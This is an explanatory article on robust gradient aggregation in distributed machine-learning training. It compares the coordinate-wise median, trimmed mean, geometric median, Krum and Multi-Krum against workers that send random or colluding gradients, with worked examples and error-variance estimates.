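# Robust gradient aggregation when some training workers send random gradients

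## Distributed training and what random gradients do to an average

Robust gradient aggregation is a set of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them send wrong gradients. Ordinary distributed training averages the gradients at every step, and a few bad ones are enough to ruin the average. Since 2017, researchers have proposed several replacements for the average. The best known are the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum, which all limit the influence of gradients far from the rest. Researchers often test these methods by having a fraction of the computers send random numbers and checking how well the model still learns.

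### Gradient descent on mini-batches

A neural network turns an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, into an output, such as a guess at the digit, by doing arithmetic with many adjustable values called parameters. The number of parameters is d. A small digit-reading network with 784 input pixels, two layers of 128 units and ten outputs has d = 118,282.

Training aims to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. This lowers the loss a little, and the calculation is then repeated at the new parameters.

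Computing the exact gradient would require a pass over all the training data at every step, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains that the mini-batch gradient equals the true gradient on average and that its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. A batch four times as large therefore halves the typical error. The gradient noise, written σ, is the standard deviation of this error per parameter.

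A model with a low loss on the training data can still handle new inputs poorly. Researchers therefore set some examples aside and measure the test accuracy, which is the fraction of these examples that the model gets right. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

### Workers, a server and one round

To train faster, engineers split the work across machines. The arrangement in most of the robustness literature has n workers, which compute gradients, and one server, which holds the parameters. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe training as a sequence of synchronous rounds:

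1. The server sends the current parameters x to all workers.
2. Each worker i draws a mini-batch, computes a gradient Vᵢ and sends it back.
3. The server combines the n vectors into one with an aggregation rule F, and updates the parameters: new x = x − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γ is the learning rate.

If a worker's vector does not arrive, the server in their model treats it as a vector of zeros.

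The usual choice for F is the average. When the workers' errors are independent, averaging n gradients divides the noise by √n, so 20 workers cut it by a factor of about 4.5. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) notes that averaging is provably optimal when every worker functions correctly. Any replacement therefore performs worse than averaging when there are no faults, and rules are compared partly by how much worse they perform. In large clusters, the machines often sum their gradients among themselves instead of using a separate server, but the average is the same.

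### Byzantine workers and random gradients

An honest worker sends the gradient it computed on its own data, while a Byzantine worker may send anything, whether because it is malicious or because it is broken. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine and h = n − f are honest, but the server does not know which are which.

Theorists assume worst-case behaviour. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the Byzantine workers can see every honest gradient, know the aggregation rule and may collude. Sending random gradients is much milder, and is the mildest deliberate misbehaviour considered here. The sender draws each entry from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the random scale, and sends the result in place of a real gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, call this the Gaussian attack and list it among the weaker ones,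 because the sender needs no information from the other workers. Crafted gradients, which exploit knowledge of the honest gradients or of the rule, do more harm for the same number of senders.

Papers that report results "under the Gaussian attack" may have run quite different tests, because the term doesn't specify the scale s of the random gradients. Xie and colleagues used s = 200. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) draws the entries from N(0, 10), at attacker shares of 0.1 and 0.2. If the 10 is a variance, as is usual in this notation, then s is about 3.2, roughly one-sixtieth of the value Xie and colleagues used.

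### Where senseless gradients come from

Hardware is the best-documented source of random gradients. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an alarm. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which a faulty GPU produced spikes in both the loss and the gradient norm while a language model was being trained on about 10,000 GPUs. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the team's monitoring system found 18 such incidents on 13 GPUs, and only three showed up as a visible failure, such as a NaN loss. On one of these GPUs, the team repeated a single matrix multiplication about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the wrong results were a value near zero, a large value with the opposite sign, and infinity.

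Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a single corrupted gradient can contaminate the update that all workers apply, and that summing the gradients hides which node sent it.

Software bugs can have the same effect. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that detected 11 known and 3 new silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used program for distributed training. Some silent bugs compute wrong values, and others synchronise the devices wrongly. With one of them, training ran for 4,000 steps, which took more than six hours, before the loss differed by 3 percent from that of a correct run.

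There is less evidence for corrupted transmission. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that error-correcting codes, the standard protection for memory, miss errors on unprotected communication paths. But Lei and colleagues found no corruption from communication in their deployment, and suspect that the several layers of checks on network links prevented it.

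Real faults resemble Gaussian noise only loosely. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits during the training of a small language model. In most runs the length of the gradient stayed near 2, but faults in the part of the computation that produces gradients raised it to between 10² and 10¹⁹, and in some runs to infinity. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks and found much smaller errors. At the worst step on the worst machine, the error was about 5 percent of the true gradient's length. A faulty chip also produces errors only occasionally, whereas the random sender in an experiment usually sends noise in every round. The random gradient is best treated as a standard stress test that is easy to reproduce and harsher than most, but not all, hardware faults.

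The shares of faulty workers in these experiments are also far higher than in a managed data centre, where 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours imply that well under 1 percent of machines are faulty at a time. Shares of 10 or 30 percent are more plausible where outsiders take part. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is intended for federated learning, in which hospitals or banks train a common model without pooling their data. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes how unvetted participants trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet. A validator scores their submissions, and the system scales each one relative to the median length so that no single participant dominates. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025), which describes that kind of scoring, lists among the threats a participant who registers several times and uploads the same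 vector each time, so one person can raise the share of faulty workers at will where registration is cheap.

### Why the average fails

In the setting of Xie and colleagues, six of 20 workers send random gradients with standard deviation s = 200. For a single parameter, the sum of the six random values has a standard deviation of 200 × √6, or about 490, because the variances of independent values add. The server divides by 20, which leaves noise of about 24.5. The other 14 workers contribute 14 times the true gradient plus their own small errors, so after the division the useful part is 14/20, or 0.7, of the true gradient. In general, with f random workers and h honest ones out of n, the noise is s√f/n and the useful part is h/n of the true gradient.

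| Random senders among 20 workers | Share | Noise in the average, per parameter (s = 200) | Useful part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 10% | 14.1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 20% | 20.0 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 30% | 24.5 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 40% | 28.3 | 0.60 |

A slightly larger learning rate makes up for the shrinkage of the useful part. The random gradients have a mean of zero, so the average still points the right way in expectation. The damage comes entirely from the noise. At the learning rate of 0.1 that Xie and colleagues used for the digit task, each parameter jumps at random by about 2.4 in every round, while the starting values in a network of this kind are typically below 0.1. Over the 500 rounds of their experiment, in which averaging failed, such jumps would accumulate to about 55 per parameter.

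A smaller learning rate does not solve this problem. McCandlish and colleagues derive how much progress a noisy gradient allows at the best possible step size. If the loss curves equally in all directions, as they also assume for simplicity, the progress per step falls by a factor of 1 + R, where R is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the useful part. If a typical entry of the true gradient is 0.01, R is (24.5 / 0.007)², or about 12 million, and the server needs roughly that many rounds to match one clean round. With the smaller scale of 3.2, six senders out of 20 still leave noise of 0.39 and an R of about 3,000.

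Clipping, a common safeguard that shortens any update above a set length, prevents very large parameter changes but doesn't change the ratio of noise to useful gradient. In the digit network, the noise vector has a length of about 8,400 and the useful part about 2.4, so less than a thousandth of the clipped step is useful. If the share of random senders stays fixed, the noise falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of workers. With 2,000 workers, 600 of them sending random gradients, the noise would still be 2.4 per parameter.

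### One worker can dictate any linear combination

An obvious repair is to give the workers unequal weights, for instance by trusting some machines more than others. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed set of non-zero weights works. Let the server compute

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

with every λᵢ different from zero, and let U be any vector whatsoever. If worker n is Byzantine, it can send

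Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁).

Substitution cancels the honest terms, leaving F = U. The plain average is the case where every weight is 1/n. If 19 honest workers all send the value 1 for some parameter, the twentieth can make the average −5 by sending 20 × (−5) − 19 = −119.

A random sender lacks the full knowledge of the other vectors that the Byzantine worker has in the proof, so it cannot choose where the model goes. In both cases, though, a vector's effect on a linear combination grows in proportion to its length, without limit. The server could set the offender's weight to zero, but, as Blanchard and colleagues remark, it would first have to detect the offender. A robust rule must make each vector's influence depend on how it compares with the others, which makes the rule non-linear.

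### Two yardsticks

Experiments compare such rules mainly by test accuracy after a fixed number of training rounds. Random guessing among ten equally common digits scores about 10 percent, so a run that ends near that level has learned nothing. Papers measure accuracy differently, which matters when comparing their results. Xie and colleagues count a digit as correct only if it is the network's first guess, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they count an image as correct if any of the first three guesses is right. The summary charts in *ByzFL* record the highest accuracy during a run, which overstates how well a rule works if the model learns well and then collapses.

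The other measure is the number of rounds until test accuracy reaches a fixed level, say 90 percent. McCandlish and colleagues measure training speed similarly, by counting the steps to a specified level of performance. Two rules may reach the same final accuracy even though one takes several times as many rounds, a difference that final accuracy alone would not show. However, the number of rounds depends on the chosen level and is undefined for a run that never reaches it.

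## How each rule turns many gradients into one

A useful aggregation rule must limit the damage from Byzantine workers and stay close to the average of the honest gradients. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) remark in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that always outputs zero is immune to Byzantine workers but learns nothing. The coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and mean-around-median process each parameter separately, while the geometric median, Krum and Multi-Krum compare whole gradient vectors.

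To compare the rules, we use an example in which seven workers (n = 7), two of them faulty (f = 2), train a model with two parameters. Workers 1 to 5 are honest and send (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.1), (1.1, 2.2) and (0.9, 1.9). Workers 6 and 7 send the random gradients (150, −90) and (60, 210). A perfect rule would return the honest average, (1.0, 2.0). The plain average of all seven vectors is about (30.7, 18.6).

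### Rules that treat each parameter separately

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the n values it received for each parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. The sorted values for the first parameter are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 60 and 150, so the median is 1.1. For the second they are −90, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 210, so the median is 2.0. The result is (1.1, 2.0), which no worker sent.

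The size of an outlier has no effect on the median. If worker 6 sent 150 million instead of 150, the result would be the same. The server can compute the median without knowing f, and the result lies between the smallest and largest honest values as long as honest workers are in the majority.

The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values of each parameter and averages the n − 2f that remain. If x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ are the sorted values, the result is

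(x₍f+1₎ + … + x₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f).

With f = 2, the server keeps 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for the first parameter and 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for the second. The averages are again (1.1, 2.0). Yin and colleagues define the rule using the fraction β of values that the server removes at each end, where β is below one half. The two definitions agree when β = f/n. The server may trim more than f values at each end, but *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that the guarantee fails if the server trims fewer.

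Both rules miss the honest average by 0.1 in the first parameter. The two random values there are large and positive, so they are at the top of the sorted list and shift its middle upwards. The trimmed mean, for instance, removes them along with the two lowest honest values, 0.8 and 0.9. The second parameter has one random value at each end of the list, and the error disappears.

Xie and colleagues proposed the mean-around-median, which uses more of the honest values. The server finds the median of each parameter and then averages the n − f values closest to it, including the median itself. In the example, the five values closest to each median (1.1 and 2.0) are the five honest ones, so the result is exactly (1.0, 2.0). The server must know f or have a good estimate of it.

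### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point z with the smallest total distance to the received vectors, ‖z − V₁‖ + … + ‖z − Vₙ‖. The average minimises the total squared distance, so a vector's pull on the result grows with its distance. In the geometric median, every vector pulls equally hard at any distance, so two random vectors cannot move the result far from five honest ones that lie close together.

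The server does not need f for this rule either, but the computation is harder. Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*, recall that even for five points there is no general formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. Servers therefore approximate the answer, most often with an iteration that Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start from a guess z.
2. Give each vector Vᵢ the weight 1/‖z − Vᵢ‖, so that distant vectors count for less.
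3. Take the weighted average as the new z, and repeat.

The iteration can converge slowly or not at all, and it divides by zero if z equals a received vector. A more complicated algorithm by Cohen and colleagues avoids these problems and brings the total distance to within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum, in time proportional to nd·log³(1/ε).

In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) apply a numerically stable version of Weiszfeld's method to the workers' updated model parameters instead of their gradients. They chose this method because it works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only an average of what the workers send. Sorting individual values or comparing individual vectors is difficult under such a protocol, but each Weiszfeld step is a weighted average. Their method requires about three times as much communication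 as plain averaging. It also relies on corrupted workers following the protocol while the average is being computed, which a fully Byzantine worker could refuse to do.

### Why Krum counts only near neighbours

Krum returns one of the vectors that the workers sent. Blanchard and colleagues show that a simpler rule, which picks the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two that collude.

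Suppose that workers 1 to 5 send the same vectors as before, but worker 6 sends (595, 2) and worker 7 sends (100, 2). The average of all seven is (100, 2), which is what worker 7 sent. Since the average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the seven vectors, worker 7's vector has the smallest sum. Its sum is about 294,000, while every honest vector has a sum above 362,000, mostly because of the distance to worker 6's vector. The server therefore adopts (100, 2), which is a hundred times too large in the first parameter. By colluding, workers 6 and 7 can make the error as large as they like. They move worker 6's vector further out and set worker 7's to the new average.

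One remedy is for the server to examine every subset of n − f vectors and keep the one with the smallest diameter (the largest distance between any two members). Distant vectors then have no influence, but the number of subsets grows exponentially. With six Byzantine workers out of 20 there are 38,760 subsets, and with 30 out of 100 there are about 3 × 10²⁵.

Krum combines the two ideas by measuring how close each vector is to its nearest neighbours only:

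1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other vectors. This sum is the vector's score.
3. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the worker with the lowest number.

With seven workers and f = 2, the server counts three neighbours for each vector. In the collusion example, worker 6 is too far away to be a neighbour of any honest vector, so it no longer affects their scores. The best honest score is 0.12. Worker 7's three nearest neighbours are all honest and about 99 away, so its score is about 29,300.

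More generally, there are at most f − 1 other Byzantine vectors near any Byzantine vector. If n is greater than 2f + 2, the server counts at least f + 1 neighbours for each vector, so at least two of a Byzantine vector's neighbours are honest. It can then only get a low score by lying close to honest vectors, which limits the harm it can do. An honest vector may also have Byzantine neighbours, but their effect on its score is bounded. It has f + 1 non-neighbours, at least one of which is honest, and every neighbour is at least as close as that one. Blanchard and colleagues use this to bound the error using only distances between honest vectors. Their proof also requires the gradient noise to be small compared with the gradient.

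With the original random gradients, the scores are as follows.

| Worker | Vector | Squared distances to the three nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 | **0.12** |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.8) | 0.08, 0.10, 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (0.8, 2.1) | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | (1.1, 2.2) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 5 | (0.9, 1.9) | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 6 (random) | (150, −90) | 30,569, 30,665, 30,672 | 91,906 |
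| 7 (random) | (60, 210) | 46,650, 46,727, 46,745 | 140,122 |

Krum returns worker 1's vector, (1.0, 2.0). The simpler rule that counts all distances would also have chosen an honest vector here, (1.1, 2.2), because random senders do not collude. But the random gradients would still have influenced that choice, because (1.1, 2.2) is the honest vector nearest to the contaminated average.

This example makes Krum look better than it is, because worker 1's gradient exactly equals the honest average. That can easily happen with two parameters but not with many. If the honest errors are independent and normally distributed, an honest worker's gradient has a 38 percent chance of being within half a standard deviation of the true gradient in one parameter, and a 15 percent chance in both of two parameters. For 100 parameters, the chance of being that close in all of them is about 10⁻⁴².

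*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) explains the geometry with a cube. A square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, and a d-dimensional cube has one of √d, so small differences in every parameter add up to a large distance. In the digit network, √d is about 344, so a typical honest vector lies about 344 times the gradient noise σ from the true gradient. With millions of parameters, no honest vector lies near the centre. Krum can only return one of the vectors it received, so its output has roughly the full noise of a single worker. The other rules reduce this noise by combining several vectors.

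### Multi-Krum and its versions

Krum keeps one worker's vector in each round and discards the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages m vectors with low scores, so m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the plain average. In the example, m = 3 selects workers 1, 5 and 3 and returns (0.9, 2.0), while m = 5 selects all the honest workers and returns (1.0, 2.0). Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, report that practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

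The name Multi-Krum refers to two different procedures. Blanchard and colleagues originally proposed running Krum, removing the chosen vector and running Krum again on the rest, until m vectors have been chosen. After each removal, the server counts one fewer neighbour when it scores a vector. With seven workers and f = 2, it would count three neighbours for the first choice, two for the second and one for the third. For the fourth it would count none, so every remaining vector, random or honest, would score zero. Their proof for this version requires n − m > 2f + 2, so it doesn't cover even a second choice in this example.

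The other version computes the scores once and takes the m gradients with the lowest scores. It is faster, because repeating Krum m times takes m times as much computation, but Blanchard and colleagues had no proof that it was robust. Damaskinos and colleagues later proved that if n is at least 2f + 3 and m is at most n − f − 2, training converges to a region where the gradient is small. Bareilles and colleagues bounded the rule's worst-case error for every m up to n − f, and their bound is lowest at m = n − f.

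Both versions are used in practice. Xie and colleagues used repeated rounds of Krum in their experiments, whereas the widely used federated-learning library Flower computes the scores once (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). The choice of m also varies. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, for example, fixes it at n − f − 2. A comparison that includes Multi-Krum should therefore state the version and the value of m.

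### When the server has the wrong f

In an experiment, the researcher knows f, the number of adversaries, and can give it to the server, but in a real deployment it may be unknown. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the Krum paper, tests Multi-Krum with m = n − f. A NeurIPS reviewer called this "a strongly omniscient choice" and asked how the server should know f.

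The seven-worker example shows what an underestimate can do. Suppose the server assumes f = 1 when there are two random senders:

- The trimmed mean removes 0.8 and 150 from the first parameter but keeps the 60, and returns (12.8, 2.0).
- The mean-around-median averages six values per parameter, including a random one each time, and returns (10.8, −13.3).
- Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 6 has to include worker 6, and returns (25.8, −13.3).
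- Krum now counts four neighbours, but worker 1 still has the lowest score, so the result remains (1.0, 2.0).

The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not use f, so this mistake cannot affect them.

Overestimating f does much less harm. With f = 3, the trimmed mean keeps one value per parameter and becomes the median, (1.1, 2.0). Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 4 leaves out one honest vector and returns (0.95, 2.05), although its guarantee at f = 3 requires more than seven workers. An operator who is unsure of f should err on the high side, within the rule's limit.

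### How many Byzantine workers each rule allows

The limits and costs below are for the standard versions, with Multi-Krum computing the scores once.

| Rule | Needs f? | Limit on f | Computing cost per round | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | f = 0 | nd | (30.7, 18.6) |
| Coordinate-wise median | No | f < n/2 | nd | (1.1, 2.0) |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | f < n/2 | nd | (1.1, 2.0) |
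| Mean-around-median | Yes | f < n/2 | nd | (1.0, 2.0) |
| Geometric median | No | f < n/2 | nd per iteration | Not worked out |
| Krum | Yes | n > 2f + 2 | n²d | (1.0, 2.0) |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | Yes, and m | n > 2f + 2 | n²d | (0.9, 2.0) |

No rule can guarantee robustness once half the workers are Byzantine. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Fixing by Mixing* with an argument that needs only one parameter. Suppose two of four workers send 0 and the other two send 1. The right answer is 0 if the honest workers sent 0, and 1 if they sent 1. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is wrong in at least one of them.

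Krum tolerates slightly fewer Byzantine workers than the median rules, eight out of 20 instead of nine. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether Krum needs n to be greater than 2f + 2. Allouah and colleagues relaxed the condition to f < n/2 by counting one more neighbour, n − f − 1 instead of n − f − 2. With five workers, two of them Byzantine, the original rule would count only one neighbour. If the two Byzantine workers sent identical vectors, both would score zero and the original rule would select one of their vectors. Counting two neighbours means each Byzantine worker's score includes its distance to at least one honest worker.

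These limits apply to the worst case. Independent random gradients almost never coincide, so two random senders would not defeat the original Krum in this way. A rule can therefore work beyond its proven limit when the Byzantine workers send only noise, but this is not guaranteed.

The limits also assume that the faults are confined to f workers. Xie and colleagues consider faults that corrupt individual entries, for instance during transmission, and can affect a different worker for each parameter. If seven workers each send a vector with one corrupted entry, each in a different position, Krum has to return a corrupted vector. The coordinate-wise median still has six good values out of seven for each of those parameters. Xie and colleagues prove that the median and the mean-around-median withstand such faults as long as fewer than half the values for each parameter are corrupted, and that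 no rule that returns one of the received vectors can do so.

### What the rules cost to compute

The plain average takes about nd operations, since the server reads each of the d entries of n vectors once. Sorting the values for every parameter takes about nd·log n. But Xie and colleagues point out that the median takes only about nd on average with a selection algorithm, which finds the middle value without sorting the whole list. The mean-around-median then needs one more pass over the values. A selection algorithm also works for the trimmed mean, because the server only has to find the two cut-off values.

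Krum compares every pair of vectors, and each comparison involves all d parameters. Its running time is proportional to n²(d + log n), where the log n comes from sorting the distances and is negligible for any large model. For the digit network and 20 workers, nd is about 2.4 million and n²d is about 47 million. The server can halve the larger figure by computing each distance once, but doubling the number of workers still quadruples the work. How much this lengthens a round depends on how long the workers take to compute their gradients.

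Implementations also have to handle the infinities and NaN values that faulty hardware can produce. A single NaN in a vector makes every distance to that vector undefined and can disrupt sorting. Damaskinos and colleagues built their versions of the rules to accept such entries, and any other library is worth checking for this before it is used on real machines.

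## Predicting each rule's error as the share grows

When the random gradients are large, a short calculation predicts how much noise each rule leaves in the update. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each honest worker sends the true gradient plus normal noise with standard deviation σ per parameter, independently of the other workers and parameters.
- Each of the f random senders draws every entry from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation s far larger than both σ and the gradient. (Random gradients about as small as the honest noise can change the ranking.)
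- The server knows f.

The error variance is the average squared difference, per parameter, between a rule's output and the true gradient. A single honest worker's gradient has an error variance of σ². If the server could identify all h honest workers, averaging their gradients would give an error variance of σ²/h.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

With many parameters, distances clearly separate the honest vectors from the random ones. The squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ², because their variances add up in each of the d parameters. The squared distance between an honest and a random vector is about d(σ² + s²). Each honest vector has n − f − 1 other honest vectors near it, one more than the number of neighbours Krum counts, so no random gradient enters its score. A random vector has no close neighbours, and if s is 20 times σ, its score is about 200 times that of an honest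 vector.

Krum therefore returns one honest vector, with an error variance of about σ². Picking the vector with the lowest score barely improves on picking an honest worker's vector at random. In the digit network, which has 118,282 parameters, the squared length of the noise typically varies by only 0.4 percent from one worker to the next, so even the least noisy of 14 honest workers has an error variance within about 1 percent of σ². Krum's error also doesn't depend on the share of random senders, so it is the same with two of them among 20 workers as with eight.

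Multi-Krum with m = h averages all h honest vectors and has an error variance of σ²/h. A smaller m gives about σ²/m. With six random senders among 20 workers, setting m = n − f − 2 averages 12 vectors instead of 14, which raises the error variance from 0.071σ² to 0.083σ². The mean-around-median also comes close to σ²/h, because the h values nearest to each median are all honest, except in the few parameters where a random value lands among them.

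### How random values shift the median

The median depends on whether a random value falls above or below it, but not on how far away the value is. In the seven-worker example, two high random values moved the median up by one place among the honest values.

When six of 20 workers send random gradients, each random value is about equally likely to land above or below the honest ones. In 31 percent of parameters, three land on each side, and the overall median equals the median of the 14 honest values. If four land above and two below, the median moves up by one place. In one parameter out of 32, or about 3,700 parameters of the digit network in every round, all six land on the same side and the median moves by three places.

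The error variance has two parts:

1. Even without random values, the median of h normal values is noisier than their average. Its variance is about (π/2)σ²/h. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference*, express this as an efficiency of 2/π, or 0.637, relative to the average.
2. The number of random values above the honest ones has a variance of f/4, like the number of heads in f coin tosses. Near the middle, neighbouring honest values are about σ√(2π)/h apart. The random displacement therefore adds (f/4) · 2πσ²/h², which equals (π/2)σ²f/h².

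The sum is

(π/2)σ² · (h + f)/h² = (π/2)σ² · n/h².

For six random senders, the two parts are 0.112σ² and 0.048σ². Neither depends on the random scale s, unlike the noise in the plain average.

The first part can be reduced without giving up robustness. Tu and colleagues correct the median by counting how many workers' values lie below each of several cut-offs around it, which raises the efficiency to up to 3/π (about 0.955). With five cut-offs, the efficiency already exceeds 0.9.

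The geometric median behaves similarly, because the random vectors shift it only by a small random amount. If d is large and the noise is equal in all parameters, the error variance is about σ²n/h², which is the coordinate-wise median's formula without the factor π/2.

### Why the trimmed mean lies in between

For each parameter, the trimmed mean sorts the workers' values and removes f from each end. This removes all f random values, because they are at the ends of the list, along with f honest ones. With six random senders among 20 workers, the server averages eight honest values and discards the other six.

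Chance again determines which honest values the server discards. If the random values split evenly, the server removes three honest values at each end and keeps the middle eight. If all six random values are at the top, it removes the six lowest honest values and keeps the highest eight. The expected error for a parameter in that second case is about 0.65σ, which is worse than the median's 0.56σ. Lopsided splits are rare enough that the trimmed mean still does better overall.

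The variance of the trimmed mean follows from a standard result in *The Empirical Edgeworth Expansion for a Studentized Trimmed Mean* (2011). One replaces each value beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, then divides the variance of the resulting values by the square of the fraction kept and by the number of values. The result requires no assumption about the size of the extreme values, so it holds however large the random gradients are.

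On average, half of the f values removed at each end are random and half are honest. The cut-off c, in units of σ, is therefore the point that a fraction f/(2h) of honest values exceed. The error variance is

σ² · (h·A + 2f·c²) / (n − 2f)²,

where A is the part of a standard normal distribution's variance that comes from values between −c and c. For six random senders, 3/14 of the honest values lie above the upper cut-off, so c is 0.79 and A is 0.110. The formula gives (1.54 + 7.52)/64, or 0.141. *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing* (2023) states the variance as an integral that also works for noise that isn't normal.

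### Predicted error for 20 workers

The table gives the error variance of each rule in units of σ². The figures are our own large-sample approximations, not published measurements.

| Random senders | Share | Multi-Krum (m = h) | Geometric median | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.056 | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.097 | about 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.063 | 0.078 | 0.104 | 0.123 | about 1 |
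| 6 | 30% | 0.071 | 0.102 | 0.141 | 0.160 | about 1 |
| 8 | 40% | 0.083 | 0.139 | 0.201 | 0.218 | about 1 |

The approximation is already useful with 20 workers. For 20 honest values and no random ones, the exact variance of the median is 0.073σ², while the formula gives 0.079σ².

Dividing 1 by an entry gives the number of honest workers whose plain average would be equally noisy. With six random senders, that number is 14 for Multi-Krum, seven for the trimmed mean, six for the median, and one for Krum. As the share of random senders grows from 10 to 40 percent, the error variance of Multi-Krum grows by half, while those of the median and the trimmed mean more than double. The trimmed mean also loses most of its lead over the median, because with eight random senders it averages only four values and is nearly a median.

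Krum clearly has the largest error of these rules at every share, but its error doesn't increase as the share grows. A chart of accuracy against share could therefore show a flat line for Krum and falling lines for the other rules. The differences between rules only matter if σ is large enough, relative to the gradient, to slow learning.

Two of the assumptions can change the ranking of the rules if they fail. One is that the server knows the exact number of random senders. If it prepares for six and there are none, Multi-Krum still averages only 14 vectors and has an error variance of 0.071σ². The trimmed mean has 0.063σ², because the middle eight of 20 honest values carry more information than eight values picked at random. The median has 0.079σ² and the plain average 0.050σ². With one random sender, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean are about level, and with two or more Multi-Krum is ahead.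 If the server instead prepares for eight and there are six, the trimmed mean's error variance rises only from 0.141σ² to 0.145σ², while Multi-Krum's rises from 0.071σ² to 0.083σ².

The other assumption is that the honest noise is normal. Occasional large errors affect averages much more than medians. If the noise is double-exponential, with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, the factor π/2 in the median's formula becomes 1/2. With many workers, the median then beats Multi-Krum at every share below one half. Such noise is less likely with large mini-batches, since an average over many examples is close to normal.

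### When Byzantine workers coordinate

When f workers send random gradients, chance determines how many of their values are high and how many are low, and the median typically moves by √f/2 places. If f Byzantine workers coordinate and all send values above the honest ones, for every parameter and in every round, the median always moves up by f/2 places. When f is 6, the median moves 3 places with coordinated workers and typically 1.2 with random ones.

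The gap between the errors from random and coordinated senders widens as the number of workers grows. At a share of 30 percent, the median's typical error with random senders is 0.40σ for 20 workers and 0.04σ for 2,000. With coordinated senders, the error levels off near 0.57σ however many workers take part, because the median always settles at about the 71st percentile of the honest distribution.

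Yin and colleagues derived error rates that cover coordinated workers. They assume that each worker holds b examples drawn from the same distribution, so σ is proportional to 1/√b. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d, the error of a model trained with each rule is of the order of

- (1/√b) · (f/n + 1/√n) for the trimmed mean, and
- (1/√b) · (f/n + 1/√n) + 1/b for the median.

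The term 1/√n is ordinary sampling noise, which shrinks as workers are added. The term f/n is the bias that coordinated workers can cause, and adding workers does not reduce it if their share stays the same. Yin and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, showing that even when the honest data are normally distributed, no algorithm can achieve an error below (1/√b) · (f/n + 1/√n), up to constants. The trimmed mean is therefore optimal in this sense for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex, and for such losses their guarantee only bounds the size of the gradient.

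The additional 1/b in the median's rate comes from skewness. If the distribution of gradients is lopsided, its median differs from its mean. Adding workers does not remove this difference, but larger batches reduce it by making the distribution of each worker's gradient more symmetric. The term is harmless if b is at least about as large as n. The trimmed mean avoids the term but requires thinner tails. Yin and colleagues assume that large gradient values are exponentially rare for the trimmed mean, but assume only bounded variance and skewness for the median.

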